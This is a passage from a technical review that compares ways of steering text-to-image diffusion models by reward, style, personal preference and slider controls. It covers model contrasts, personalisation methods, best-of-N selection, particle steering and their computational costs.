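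The table shows results for the prompt "astronaut in spaceship". The colour scores run from 1 to 10 and compare one channel's average brightness with the average of all three.

| Direction | Red score | Blue score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 4.3 | 37.1 |
| Towards red | 9.4 | 4.5 | 34.5 |
| Away from red | 2.1 | 4.4 | 34.0 |
| Towards purple | 5.0 | 9.6 | 34.2 |
| Towards red and purple | 8.9 | 8.3 | 33.7 |

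The red control changed red strongly in both directions and barely changed blue. The purple control acted as a blue control, slightly lowering the red score even though its training images had red and blue raised by the same factor. Prompt match fell in every direction that Lu and colleagues tried, including those not shown here. On 500 ordinary prompts, the red contrast raised the red score from 5.9 to 6.8 and lowered PickScore from 22.11 to 21.85.

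Their next experiment suppressed an artistic style even when the prompt asked for it, which a company might want for copyright reasons. They took a publicly shared model that imitates Studio Ghibli films and subtracted it from Stable Diffusion XL:

prediction = base − w × (Ghibli model − base)

The alternative was a negative prompt, "Studio Ghibli, ghibli, anime film still, hand-drawn animation, cel shading". Lu and colleagues measured style with a network that compares styles independently of content, and medium with a "photo margin", which is positive when CLIP scores the image as closer to "a realistic photograph" of the scene than to "an anime illustration" of it.

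| Method, on prompts naming Studio Ghibli | Style removed | Photo margin |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | −1.78 |
| Negative prompt | 0.090 | +1.92 |
| Subtracting the Ghibli model, w = 0.7 | 0.090 | −2.10 |
| Subtracting the Ghibli model, w = 1 | 0.159 | −2.20 |

At equal suppression, the negative prompt made illustrations look more like photographs, while subtracting the model kept them as illustrations. Subtraction also changed the picture less. CLIP similarity to the base model's image was 0.92 with subtraction and 0.82 with the negative prompt.

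The comparison is somewhat unfair to the negative prompt, which listed "hand-drawn animation" and "cel shading" as well as the studio's name, so some drift away from illustration was to be expected. A negative prompt with only the studio's name would have been a better test. For van Gogh, the negative prompt included "oil painting", yet neither method pushed the images towards photography, and their photo margins were similar (−0.52 and −0.42). The advantage thus appears for one of the two styles, on twelve prompts with one image each.

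### When the models fit together, and what they cost

The models must share a compressed image code, noise schedule, prediction type and method of encoding prompts. Otherwise, their predictions for the same z do not refer to the same thing. Lu and colleagues combined models from the Stable Diffusion XL family in most of their tests and from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family in a few.

The target must also be a valid probability distribution, and subtracting a model can make it invalid. Suppose the base model's images follow N(0,1) and a style model's images follow N(0,0.5), which is narrower because a style covers only some of the possible pictures. Subtracting the style with w = 1 gives the target an inverse variance of 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so its density is completely flat. With larger w, the density grows without limit away from the centre. Lu and colleagues assume that this does not happen.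 If it did, the sampler would still return an image, so the user would get no warning. The risk is greatest when the subtraction is strong, as it was for van Gogh, where they needed w = 3.1 to match the negative prompt.

Contrasts with equal scales can still have unequal influence on the image. Lu and colleagues set all the scales to 1 when they combined five contrasts, for human preference, safety, redness, realism and ImageReward. The safety contrast had an average size of 26.3, but the ImageReward contrast averaged only 4.7 because the model tuned on ImageReward data hardly differed from the base model.

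Every distinct model has to run at every step. Lu and colleagues timed this on an H100 graphics processor:

| Setting | Seconds per image | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.18 | 11.5 |
| Two contrasts | 12.53 | 26.2 |
| Five contrasts (eight models) | 24.93 | 45.7 |

Each extra model adds about 3.1 seconds of generation time and 4.9 GB of memory. A new contrast adds one model if its unfavoured side is the anchor, which is already running, or two if both sides are new models. Storing the tuned models as LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights on a shared network, should save most of the extra memory but would not reduce the number of network runs. Lu and colleagues have not measured the memory saving.

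Merging the models' weights avoids the extra runs, and it performed better here than in the Diffusion Blend tests. Lu and colleagues summed the weight changes of five tuned models, multiplied the total by 0.3 and tested the merged network on 200 prompts. It nearly matched their own method on PickScore (22.57 against 22.59), ImageReward (1.13 against 1.15) and safety (0.931 against 0.940). Its images were less red (5.8 against 6.4) but more realistic (3.5 against 2.6). With the full weight changes, realism fell to 2.2, so the scale matters. If the balance between qualities seldom changes, a merged network with a well-chosen scale may be the better option, and it takes about an eighth of the running time.

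## Can the control be learned from examples or from one person's choices?

The controls described so far each start from a named attribute, such as visual appeal, safety or a particular artist's style. But people often know which of two pictures they prefer without being able to say why. Some methods therefore learn the control from a person's past choices or from likes and dislikes during a session. Others need only two contrasting prompts that mark the ends of a scale.

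### Turning four choices into an input

In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained one generator to serve thousands of people. Their method, PPD, gives a vision-language model four of a user's earlier choices, each with a prompt, the image the user picked and the image the user rejected. PPD then represents the user by a list of numbers, called an embedding, taken from one of the model's inner layers. A simple ID for each user would not have worked for anyone who arrived after training.

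The embedding enters the generator through cross-attention, as the prompt does. PPD adds a parallel set of attention layers for the user and sums the results:

output = attention(image, prompt) + attention(image, user)

The original generator, Stable Cascade, stays frozen while the new layers train on Pick-a-Pic with the DPO loss for diffusion models. If one user picked image A over B and another picked B over A, ordinary DPO would have contradictory training data. PPD can fit both choices because each is paired with a different user embedding. The researchers also randomly replaced the embedding with zeros during training, so the network can still generate images without tailoring them to a particular user.

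To check that the embeddings differ between people, Dang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 300 users had made the choices. The right user was among its top 16 guesses 90 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for random guessing. But recognising a user is easier than knowing what they like. The examples include the user's prompts, and someone who always asks for cars would stand out whatever style of picture they prefer. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the middle layers of a 32-layer model were best for telling users apart, while the top four were best for separating one user's liked images from the disliked ones. Its method gives the generator both kinds of information.

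### Results for new users

Dang and colleagues tested PPD on 277 users from the training data and 192 new ones, with one new prompt each. GPT-4o saw four of the user's choices and picked which of two new images that person would prefer. PPD beat untuned Stable Cascade in 83 per cent of comparisons for familiar users and 78 per cent for new ones. (The paper's abstract gives 76 per cent for new users.)

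Untuned Stable Cascade is a weak baseline for testing personalisation. Tuning on Pick-a-Pic tends to improve images for most people, so some of the 78 per cent may reflect that general improvement rather than the individual's preferences. Running the same network with another user's embedding would separate the two effects. GPT-4o, the judge, matched users' real choices only 83 per cent of the time. If its errors were random, even a perfect method could score no more than that. PPD scored 83 per cent for familiar users, perhaps because the generated pairs were easier to judge or because GPT-4o favoured images that most people would like.

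A later test found a smaller benefit. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PPD and compared it with untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 for 631 Pick-a-Pic users, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. PPD won 58.5 per cent of comparisons. Adding a written profile of the user to the prompt won 55.7 per cent, so the learned embedding added less than three points. Their own method, which fits a reward model to each user and runs it during generation, won 63.0 per cent. They had an interest in promoting that method and may not have found PPD's best settings, but their test covered more people and used ten images for each.

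Bai and colleagues also measured how much fitting a reward model to each person improves its predictions. For users with 31 to 60 recorded choices, a model with the same weights for everyone predicted 69 per cent of new choices correctly, and a model with weights fitted to each person predicted 77 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so most of the improvement over guessing comes from shared taste.

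### Blending one user with another

PPD can interpolate between preferences, but the evidence comes from three artificial "users". Dang and colleagues relabelled the training pairs with CLIP, the aesthetic score and HPSv2, and treated each as a user, represented by (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). PPD achieved 54 to 77 per cent of the score improvement of separate DPO models, each tuned for one reward. The researchers then requested mixtures that were not in the training data, such as (0.2, 0, 0.8). The image's score on a reward rose as that reward's weight increased. They show this for only one prompt and report no test that blends two real people's preferences.

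*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to blending people, because it represents a new user as a weighted mixture of embeddings learned for 1,000 training users. The training users came from the dataset of Mo and colleagues, where most users are simulated by a language model, each with about fifty assigned likes and dislikes. For a new user, Premier needs about eight liked images and adjusts only the mixture's weights until the generator reproduces those images well. The adjustment takes 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

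The main obstacle was that the generator ignored the embeddings and learned what people like in general. Premier counters this with a dispersion loss, which pushes the effects of different users' embeddings apart. The ViPer score, an automatic estimate of whether a user would like an image, was 0.40 for untuned FLUX, 0.45 for Premier without the dispersion loss and 0.69 with it. In a separate test, cutting the number of training users from 1,000 to 100 lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.50, presumably because there were fewer tastes to mix.

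The mixture worked better than learning a new embedding from scratch when there were fewer than eight liked images, and worse when there were more. Forty human experts preferred Premier's images to those from competing methods, but they judged on another person's behalf after seeing six images that person had liked. The optimiser sets the mixture's weights, and the study does not test whether a user could set them by hand to move between two tastes.

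### Finding the feature behind a click

A user's wishes can also change from picture to picture, which a stored profile will miss. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap*, 2026) inferred those wishes during a session by adapting relevance feedback, an old search-engine technique. Their system, HRFD, shows eight images per round, and the user marks each as liked or disliked. A vision-language model labels each image using a fixed list of 26 visual features, such as art style, layout and brightness.

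For features without a natural order, HRFD calculates an odds ratio for each possible value:

odds ratio = (liked with it × disliked without it) / (liked without it × disliked with it)

Suppose four images are watercolours and four are anime, and the user likes three of the watercolours and one of the anime images. HRFD starts every count at 1 to avoid dividing by zero, so watercolour has an odds ratio of (4 × 4)/(2 × 2) = 4 and anime has one of (2 × 2)/(4 × 4) = 0.25. The chance of trying a value in the next round is proportional to its odds ratio, so watercolour is 16 times as likely as anime. The counts accumulate over the session, and rounds in which nearly all or nearly none of the images share a value have little effect.

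Treating each feature separately helps when the liked images share some features but not others. Suppose two liked images have dramatic lighting, but one has a centred layout and the other a diagonal one. If the disliked images have flat lighting and a mixture of layouts, the odds ratio for dramatic lighting rises while those for the two layouts stay near 1. HRFD then mostly keeps the dramatic lighting and continues to try both layouts.

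Ordered features, such as brightness, need a different calculation. If a user likes images at 0.5 and rejects those at 0.1 and 0.9, both groups average 0.5, so comparing the averages would show no preference. HRFD takes the average value of the liked images as a centre and measures each image's distance from it. When disliked images lie clearly further away than liked ones, it samples new values near the centre. Otherwise it samples the whole range.

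This rule fails for someone who likes very dark and very bright images but dislikes those in between. The centre is then 0.5, a level the user dislikes. HRFD at first keeps sampling the whole range, but it automatically fixes a feature once the best estimate has stayed the same for four rounds. By the published rules, it could therefore settle on medium brightness.

The system also works through the features in three tiers, starting with style and mood, then composition and lighting, then fine detail. Without the tiers, choosing an image for its style would also count as a preference for its accidental brightness, much as one preference label covers both the good and bad points of a picture. Fifteen people tested HRFD by trying to recreate target images. They needed 11.2 rounds on average, compared with 14.6 without the tiers and 13.9 with APPO, an earlier method that uses a language model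 to infer all preferences together.

The instructions made the task somewhat easier by requiring participants to judge each image as a whole, rather than by one appealing detail, and to keep their preferences stable. Real users may do neither. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list also limits what users can express.

### Working from one liked image

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ask for a single picture that the user likes. A vision-language model describes it with keywords for style, mood, theme and visual elements such as colour and composition. It then expands the user's prompt with fitting objects and plans where to put them. The keywords also change the prompt's embedding directly:

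new embedding = prompt embedding + α × (part of keyword embedding perpendicular to the prompt embedding)

The method uses only the perpendicular part, which is meant to keep the keywords from changing what the prompt already specifies. The number α sets the strength, and sample images become more like the reference as α rises from 0 to 1.1.

The system cannot tell from one picture why someone likes it, so it carries over all four kinds of feature. When Li and colleagues surveyed people on their reasons for choosing an image, style accounted for 26.5 per cent of answers, visual elements for 24.9, mood for 22.9 and theme for 21.4. A system that had to guess the reason from one image would usually be wrong. Li and colleagues give no rule for combining liked images with conflicting features, and instead let the user edit the keywords, prompt and layout over several rounds.

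In another test, participants first chose between two pictures and then between the groups of images generated from them. They chose the group that matched their first choice 89 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the system only rewrote the prompt. Their preferences therefore usually carried over to the generated images, although the test does not show whether this was because the system picked up the feature they had liked.

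### Sliders from contrasting prompts

Concept Sliders, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, gave the user a control for one visual concept at a time. For the condition of a car, the developer supplies "a car" as the base prompt, "brand new" for one end and "wrecked" for the other. The target prediction is

base + η (prediction for "brand new" − prediction for "wrecked")

where η is the strength. This has the same form as guidance between high and low quality, with prompts in place of quality levels. A small LoRA adapter learns to reproduce the target, and the user then scales the adapter up or down.

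*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) skips the training and calculates the formula while making the image. The first steps use only the base prompt, which settles the main content before the slider takes effect. Each later step needs three network runs, and an image takes 9.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 for a trained slider. Training a slider for one concept takes 22 minutes, so skipping it saves time for anyone who wants fewer than a few hundred images per concept.

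Ezra and colleagues also define three measures of a good slider. Range is how far the concept changes between the two ends, smoothness is how evenly it changes along the way, and preservation is how close the image stays to the original. The table gives results for ten concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Range (higher is better) | Unevenness (lower is better) | Change from original (lower is better) |
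|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 2.54 | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| FreeSliders | 2.85 | 0.283 | 0.018 |

The advantage in range is well within the reported spread, and smoothness is about equal. The clearest gain is in preservation, but that measure also includes the change the user asked for, so it can't isolate side effects.

Equal steps on a slider rarely produce equal visible changes. The default scale may end before a smile reaches its full width, or most of the change may happen in one step. To correct this, Ezra and colleagues generate images at 13 strengths, find where the concept stops growing relative to the damage to the picture, and respace the steps. This raised their combined score from 2.26 to 3.11 for Concept Sliders and from 3.04 to 3.56 for FreeSliders. Calibrating one concept takes 390 images and 31 minutes, which is longer than training a slider.

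*Text Slider* (2025) describes a training method that uses less compute and adjusts only the text encoder, so the same adapter can work with different generators. The developer also lists concepts to preserve, such as age and gender when the slider controls a smile. This protects against side effects the developer anticipated.

### Several sliders together

Separately trained sliders interfere with one another. *CompSlider* (Zhu, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) shows that applying a smile slider before an age slider gives a young person with a closed smile, while applying them in the reverse order at the same strengths gives an open smile.

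CompSlider sets 16 attributes at once. Its training resembles MIRO's. Attribute classifiers score about three million images, and the scores become the slider values. A network with 277 million parameters turns these values and the prompt into an image embedding, which a frozen generator uses as if it came from a reference picture. The generator must therefore accept image embeddings as well as text.

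Some combinations of attributes are rare in the training images, so the network could learn that older people smile less. To prevent this, training also uses random combinations of slider values. A second network receives two of the resulting embeddings and must predict how far apart their settings were on each slider. It can do this only if each slider has its own recognisable effect. Another loss keeps the embeddings similar when their settings are nearly the same, to preserve a person's identity.

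Zhu and colleagues compared CompSlider with Concept Sliders on 300 prompts, using five sliders. Entanglement, the unwanted effect of one slider on other attributes, was 14 per cent for CompSlider and 27 per cent for Concept Sliders. Continuity, which measures how well a slider's value matches the strength of its attribute, was 81 per cent for CompSlider and 73 per cent for Concept Sliders. The methods used different generators, which may explain part of these differences. CompSlider's 16 sliders are also fixed in training, so users cannot add their own.

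### What has to run besides the generator

None of these methods except that of Bai and colleagues runs a reward model during generation, but several depend on another outside model.

| Method | The user supplies | Training needed | Several controls at once | Language or vision model at generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD | Four past choices | New attention layers, once for all users | One embedding for all tastes, blended only for artificial users | Once per user |
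| Premier | About eight liked images | Shared adapters, then 30 minutes per user | One embedding for all tastes | No |
| HRFD | Likes and dislikes each round | None | 26 features, in three tiers | Every round |
| Instant preference alignment | One liked image | None | Four kinds of keyword with one strength setting | Yes |
| Concept Sliders | A strength for each concept | One adapter per concept | Yes, with interference | No |
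| FreeSliders | Contrasting prompts and a strength | None | Yes, shown for age and smile | No |
| CompSlider | Values for up to 16 sliders | One network for all sliders | Yes | No |

PPD has the lightest dependency, because its embedding does not change with the prompt and a service could store it. HRFD takes about 32 seconds per round, including 11 for the vision-language model, so a user waits about six minutes in a typical session. Instant preference alignment needs no training, but it takes about 180 seconds per image, compared with 7 for the plain generator.

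The control's meaning also depends on the outside vision-language model. Li and colleagues found that different models extracted somewhat different keywords from the same liked picture, so a service that replaces its model may change the images a user gets even if the user's preferences haven't changed.

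## How does this compare with steering by an external reward model?

External reward guidance leaves the generator unchanged and runs a reward model during generation. A user can then steer by any quality that a program can score without retraining the generator, but every image takes extra computation. A simpler related method, best-of-N selection, runs the reward model only on finished images.

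### Choosing the best of N images

In best-of-N selection, the generator makes N images for a prompt from different starting noise, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method needs only the finished images from the generator, so it works with any system.

Its limits follow from a short formula. Let p(x) be the generator's probability for an image x, and let F(x) be the share of its images for the same prompt that score lower than x. The method returns x only if one of the N images is x and the other N − 1 all score lower, so

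probability of returning x = N × F(x)^(N−1) × p(x)

With N = 128, an image that outscores 99 per cent of the others becomes about 36 times as likely to appear, and an average one almost never appears. No image can become more than 128 times as likely. If the generator produces the wanted kind of picture once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of getting one in 128 attempts is only 1.3 per cent. Returns also diminish as N grows. When scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 images averages 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 8 averages 1.4, and the best of 128 only 2.6.

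Dufour and colleagues ran this procedure on MIRO and on the matching baseline trained without scores, using the same reward model to pick each image and to score the result. A single MIRO image beat the best of 128 baseline images on visual appeal and HPSv2. The best of four MIRO images matched the best of 128 baseline images on PickScore, and the best of eight matched it on ImageReward. If both generators' scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, MIRO's average would be about 1.2 standard deviations higher on ImageReward, 1.6 on PickScore and at least 2.6 on visual appeal and HPSv2.

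The baseline was weak, as in the comparison of training speed. A generator already tuned for appeal would start from a higher average and need fewer attempts. Dufour and colleagues do not report best-of-N results for such a generator.

Selection also works on top of MIRO. The table shows what happened when different reward models chose among 128 MIRO images.

| Reward model that chose | Aesthetic | ImageReward | GenEval |
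|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 6.28 | 1.11 | 68 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.81 | 1.04 | 63 |
| ImageReward | 6.28 | 1.61 | 75 |
| HPSv2 | 6.28 | 1.35 | 74 |
| PickScore | 6.27 | 1.32 | 74 |

Choosing by appeal alone gave prettier pictures that followed the prompt less well. Choosing by any of the other three reward models raised GenEval by six or seven points and left appeal almost unchanged. Dufour and colleagues put the computation for 128 images at 532 trillion operations, about a third of what FLUX-dev uses for one image. That figure is 128 times what the generator uses for one image, so it leaves out the 128 calls to the reward model.

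### Following the reward's gradient

Gradient guidance tries to improve a single image as it forms. At each noise level t, the procedure is:

1. The generator predicts the velocity v for the noisy image z.
2. The sampler estimates the finished image as z − tv.
3. The decoder turns the estimate into pixels, and the reward model scores it.
4. The program works backwards through the reward model, decoder and generator to find how a small change in z would change the score.
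5. The sampler takes its usual step and adds a push in the direction that raises the score.

The network's predicted velocity is the mean of ε − x, not its exact value, so the estimate in the second step is the mean of all the pictures that z could still become. Early in generation, this mean is blurry, and its score may have little to do with the scores of those pictures.

Suppose an image is a single number that can end up only at −1 or 1, and the reward is x². Both outcomes score 1, so changing the noisy image cannot help, and the correct gradient is zero. However, a noisy image exactly between the two outcomes has an estimate of 0, which scores 0, and the estimate for one slightly closer to 1 scores a little more. Gradient guidance therefore pushes the second image further toward 1 for no benefit.

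Diffusion Blend also relies on an approximation, but a milder one. It replaces the exact value of a noisy image with the average reward of the pictures that image could become, whereas gradient guidance uses the reward of the average picture.

To steer along several axes, the sampler multiplies each reward's gradient by the user's weight for that axis and adds the results. Cheng and colleagues first scale the gradients to equal length, so that a reward that changes steeply cannot dominate. The method also requires rewards with useful gradients. JPEG file size has none, and neither does a rule such as "the detector finds exactly three cats".

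### Keeping the most promising candidates

Particle methods avoid gradients by developing several images, called particles, at once and copying the promising ones. Raghav Singhal and colleagues introduced the best-known example, Feynman-Kac (FK) steering, in 2025. Every particle takes a denoising step, and the reward model scores an estimate of each finished image. The sampler then draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ sets the strength of the steering.

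For example, with λ = 10, four particles that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have probabilities of 3, 9, 24 and 64 per cent. The best one fills between two and three of the four places on average, and the worst usually disappears. Copies of a particle start identical, so the sampler must add fresh noise to make them diverge.

The early estimates are as blurry here as in gradient guidance, but a particle method can correct for them. If each weight uses the change in score since the previous round, the weights along a path multiply to e^(λ × final score), whatever the estimates were in between. With enough particles, the images then follow the generator's distribution reweighted by that factor. With only four, a particle that would have produced a good image may be dropped early, and later rounds cannot bring it back. Lu and colleagues' published version uses the full score in every round, so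 it counts the reward repeatedly and steers more strongly than a factor of e^(λ × final score) would.

CoDe, by Anuj Singh and colleagues (2025), is a greedier search. It divides generation into blocks, makes several candidates for each block, estimates the final image each would lead to, and continues only from the best.

All such methods choose among images the generator proposes, so finding a rare quality takes many candidates. In sample images from Lu and colleagues, steering by the contrast between a "red" and a "non-red" model reddened pictures more directly than FK steering with a reward model trained on the same colour data.

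### Optimising the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image. A program can therefore generate an image, score it, calculate how each number in the noise affected the score, adjust the noise slightly and repeat. The reward model scores only finished images, so blurry estimates are no longer a problem. But every round requires a full generation and a backward pass through all its steps.

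This makes the method most practical for generators that need only one step. ReNO, which Luca Eyring and colleagues published in 2024, optimises the noise for such generators. Their later Noise Hypernetworks train a network to supply improved noise directly, which, as Dufour and colleagues note, spreads the computation over many images. The reward model is then used during training instead of at generation time.

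The optimiser must also keep the noise similar to ordinary random noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts a standard image from 16,384 random numbers, and a random vector of that size almost always has a length close to 128. The generator has learned to handle little besides such noise, so a vector that grows much longer or develops a regular pattern may produce poor images regardless of the reward model's score. None of the direct comparisons below includes noise optimisation.

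### A small classifier for noisy images

*PC-Flow* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) falls between a learned control and an external reward model. It keeps the generator frozen and trains a small separate network to score noisy images, so the sampler doesn't need an estimate of the finished picture. This is similar to Dhariwal and Nichol's earlier classifier guidance, but uses human preferences in place of image classes.

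The classifier S returns a number between 0 and 1, and its gradient changes the velocity:

guided velocity = v − γ [t/(1 − t)] ∇log S(z)

where γ sets the strength. The paper prints a plus sign, which does not follow from its own equation for the score field and would steer towards disliked images. Its results suggest that the software uses the right sign.

For training, the researchers took pairs from Pick-a-Pic and looked at each image at two neighbouring noise levels. The loss is

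−log σ(k [log S(cleaner winner)/S(noisier winner) − log S(cleaner loser)/S(noisier loser)])

with k a constant. The classifier thus learns to give a score that rises more for the winner than for the loser as noise disappears. The formula has the shape of DPO, but it compares two noise levels, whereas DPO compares a tuned model with a reference model. Training took 2,000 steps on two A6000 graphics processors. A frozen image network extracts the features, and a two-layer network turns them into a score.

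The paper also proves that this guidance tilts the distribution consistently from one noise level to the next, provided that S at a noisy image equals its average over the slightly cleaner images that could follow. The loss does not enforce this condition, so the guarantee does not extend to the trained classifier.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, images generated with the classifier beat images generated without it in 61 to 77 per cent of comparisons on PartiPrompts, depending on the automatic score used. The aesthetic gain looks fragile. On the HPSv2 prompts, the aesthetic score rose from 5.90 without the classifier to 6.14 at the chosen strength of γ = 0.10, but it fell to between 5.84 and 5.87 at strengths of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.20. The other three scores were higher with the classifier than without it at all four strengths.

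People also compared PC-Flow's images with those from four other generators on 300 prompts. PC-Flow received 26 to 29 per cent of the votes on general preference, visual appeal and prompt match, while its base model received 10 to 14 per cent. An even split would have given each system 20 per cent.

Wang and colleagues describe the results as equal to DPO, but their tables include neither a DPO model nor any other form of reward guidance. They also trained the appeal and prompt-match classifiers on the same overall choices, so neither isolates one quality. The difference between the two is that the prompt-match classifier takes the prompt as input.

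### Diffusion Blend against gradients and search

Cheng and colleagues compared Diffusion Blend with gradient guidance and with CoDe, which they ran with 20 candidates and blocks of five steps. As in their other tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they used ImageReward to measure prompt match and VILA to measure appeal. The table gives the combined reward, calculated from the two published scores.

| Weight on prompt match | Base model | Diffusion Blend | CoDe | Gradient guidance |
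|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| **Seconds per image** | **5.5** | **11.1** | **185.3** | **121.6** |

(The paper's text says that the blend's gain at equal weights was 1.95 times CoDe's and 1.33 times that of gradient guidance. The scores imply that these two figures have changed places.)

The blend was far faster and usually better, but CoDe beat it when prompt match mattered most. CoDe had the higher ImageReward score at all three settings, for example 0.41 against 0.36 with a weight of 0.8. But even with all the weight on appeal, CoDe raised the VILA score only from −0.14 to 0.01, while the tuned model reached 0.47. This may be because twenty candidates often include one with the right objects and colours, but seldom one that looks much better than the rest.

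The blend's advantage was clearer on 700 GenEval-style prompts. With equal weights, its combined reward was 0.30, compared with 0.03 for CoDe and −0.04 for gradient guidance. With a weight of 0.8 on prompt match, gradient guidance scored −0.31, worse than the untuned model's −0.17.

The blend has an advantage in these tests because Cheng and colleagues tuned its models on prompts that closely resemble the test prompts, while CoDe and gradient guidance had no training. In the single-prompt test on Stable Diffusion XL, the blend raised ImageReward from −1.05 to 0.25 at equal weights, while CoDe raised it only to −0.89. The researchers suggest that the larger model's decoder is more sensitive to noise in the unfinished estimates, which would make CoDe's choices less reliable.

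JPEG file size provides no gradient, so gradient guidance could not optimize for it in the test that combined appeal with small files. CoDe could use file size as a reward, but its combined score at equal weights was 0.12, compared with 0.59 for the blend.

### Contrastive Gradient Guidance against FK steering

Lu and colleagues compared their combination of five contrasts with FK steering on 500 prompts. They gave FK steering the average of five rewards.

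| Measure | Base model | FK steering | Five contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.11 | 22.26 | 22.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
| Redness | 5.91 | 5.88 | 5.94 |
| Photographic realism | 3.50 | 3.76 | 4.12 |
| Safety | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.974 |

The contrasts scored higher on every axis, but the evidence is stronger for some axes than for others. The 95 per cent intervals overlap for realism (3.76 ± 0.39 and 4.12 ± 0.34) and for safety (0.958 ± 0.018 and 0.974 ± 0.014). A repeat of the five-contrast run on another machine gave 3.82 for realism and 0.962 for safety, which removes most of the lead. The PickScore advantage remained, at 22.45. The difference in redness is tiny on a scale from 1 to 10.

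Averaging five rewards also handicaps FK steering. The reward with the widest spread has the most influence on which particles survive, and a good score on one axis can offset a bad one on another. A version that rescaled the rewards or set a minimum safety score might have balanced the axes differently.

The two approaches can share one sampling run, because a contrast changes how each particle moves and FK steering decides which particles continue. Lu and colleagues combined the red contrast with FK steering on PickScore:

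| Method | PickScore | Redness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.11 | 5.91 |
| FK steering on PickScore | 22.21 | 5.61 |
| Red contrast | 21.85 | 6.80 |
| Both | 22.26 | 7.02 |

Adding the reward model recovered the quality lost with the red contrast. The combination also scored slightly higher on redness than the contrast alone, although FK steering alone had lowered redness. This test has no confidence intervals, so the rise may be due to chance.

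### What each method costs

With learned controls, most of the computation for steering happens before the first request. MIRO needs reward labels for 16 million training images, which took 369 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about 0.08 seconds per image for all seven reward models. This was 25 per cent of the computation for preparing the data, while writing synthetic captions took over 55 per cent. VQAScore alone accounted for 238 of the 369 hours. Leaving it out would cut the labelling share to 11 per cent, but in a test with web captions, doing so lowered MIRO's GenEval score from 57 to 52, the same as the baseline.

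Best-of-128 selection calls the reward model 128 times per request, so 125,000 requests take as many calls as labelling 16 million images. A popular image service would quickly pass 125,000 requests, but a research group that wants a few thousand images would do better to avoid the labelling.

The table compares generation times. Cheng and colleagues report ratios for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Lu and colleagues report them for Stable Diffusion XL, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

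| Method | Cost before the first image | Reward model at generation time | Time compared with one ordinary image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRO | Labels for all training images | No | About 1 |
| Diffusion Blend, two rewards | One tuned model per reward | No | 2.0 |
| Diffusion Blend, one random model per step | One tuned model per reward | No | 1.0 |
| Five contrasts | None if the tuned models exist | No | 7.8 |
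| FK steering, four particles | None | Yes, one reward | 13.7 |
| Gradient guidance | None | Yes, with a backward pass | 22 |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | None | Yes | 34 |
| Best of 128 | None | Once per finished image | 128, plus scoring |

Lu and colleagues report 43.6 seconds for FK steering, but they timed it with a single reward, so the five-reward version in their quality test would have taken longer. Generating four ordinary images takes about 13 seconds on the same hardware, so most of the 43.6 seconds probably went into decoding and scoring the estimates. A sampler that called the reward model less often could save much of that time. FK steering needs 29.5 GB of memory, compared with 45.7 GB for five contrasts, because it holds one generator instead of eight.

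Diffusion Blend also has to generate many images before the time it saves makes up for its training. Each tuned model needed about 96,000 generated images to converge. If those took as long to generate as ordinary images, Diffusion Blend with two tuned models would take less total time than CoDe after roughly 6,000 images, and less than gradient guidance after roughly 9,500. The true figures are higher because this estimate leaves out the time spent updating the networks.

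The base model could make about eight ordinary images in the time that five contrasts take, and 34 in the time that CoDe takes. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report how well plain best-of-N selection would do given the same time.

### Adding and replacing quality axes

An external reward model can steer towards a quality that nobody considered when training the generator. For example, a magazine might need space for a headline at the top of each picture, and a short program can check for that. Best-of-N and particle methods could use the program immediately. MIRO would need new labels and at least one more round of training, and a contrast-based method would need a tuned model that shows or lacks the feature.

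Developers can also replace a poor reward model without changing the generator. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA-Reward, which combines a 4.2-billion-parameter vision-language model with a separate LoRA adapter for each axis. Adding an axis means training another adapter, either on pairs of images or on images marked acceptable or unacceptable.

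On MJ-Bench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of images, LLaVA-Reward picked the safer image 92 per cent of the time when ties were excluded. The figures for PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward were 42, 41 and 39 per cent, all below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Zhou and colleagues also report that choosing among candidates with LLaVA-Reward during generation improved images more than choosing with HPSv2 or ImageReward. A generator trained on safety labels from the older models would keep their errors until someone relabelled its data and retrained it. However, LLaVA-Reward is a large model, and a particle method has to run it many times for every image.

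External guidance may also suit personal taste, because taste differs for every user. Bai and colleagues tested their own method, which runs a reward model fitted to each person, and found that it did better than the learned user embedding.

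## Does each control change only the quality it is meant to change?

A user who turns up visual appeal expects a more attractive picture that follows the prompt as closely as before. A response table shows whether this happens. Each row gives the scores with one control turned on alone, and each column is a measured quality. A perfect control would raise the score in its own column and leave the other scores in its row the same as with all controls off.

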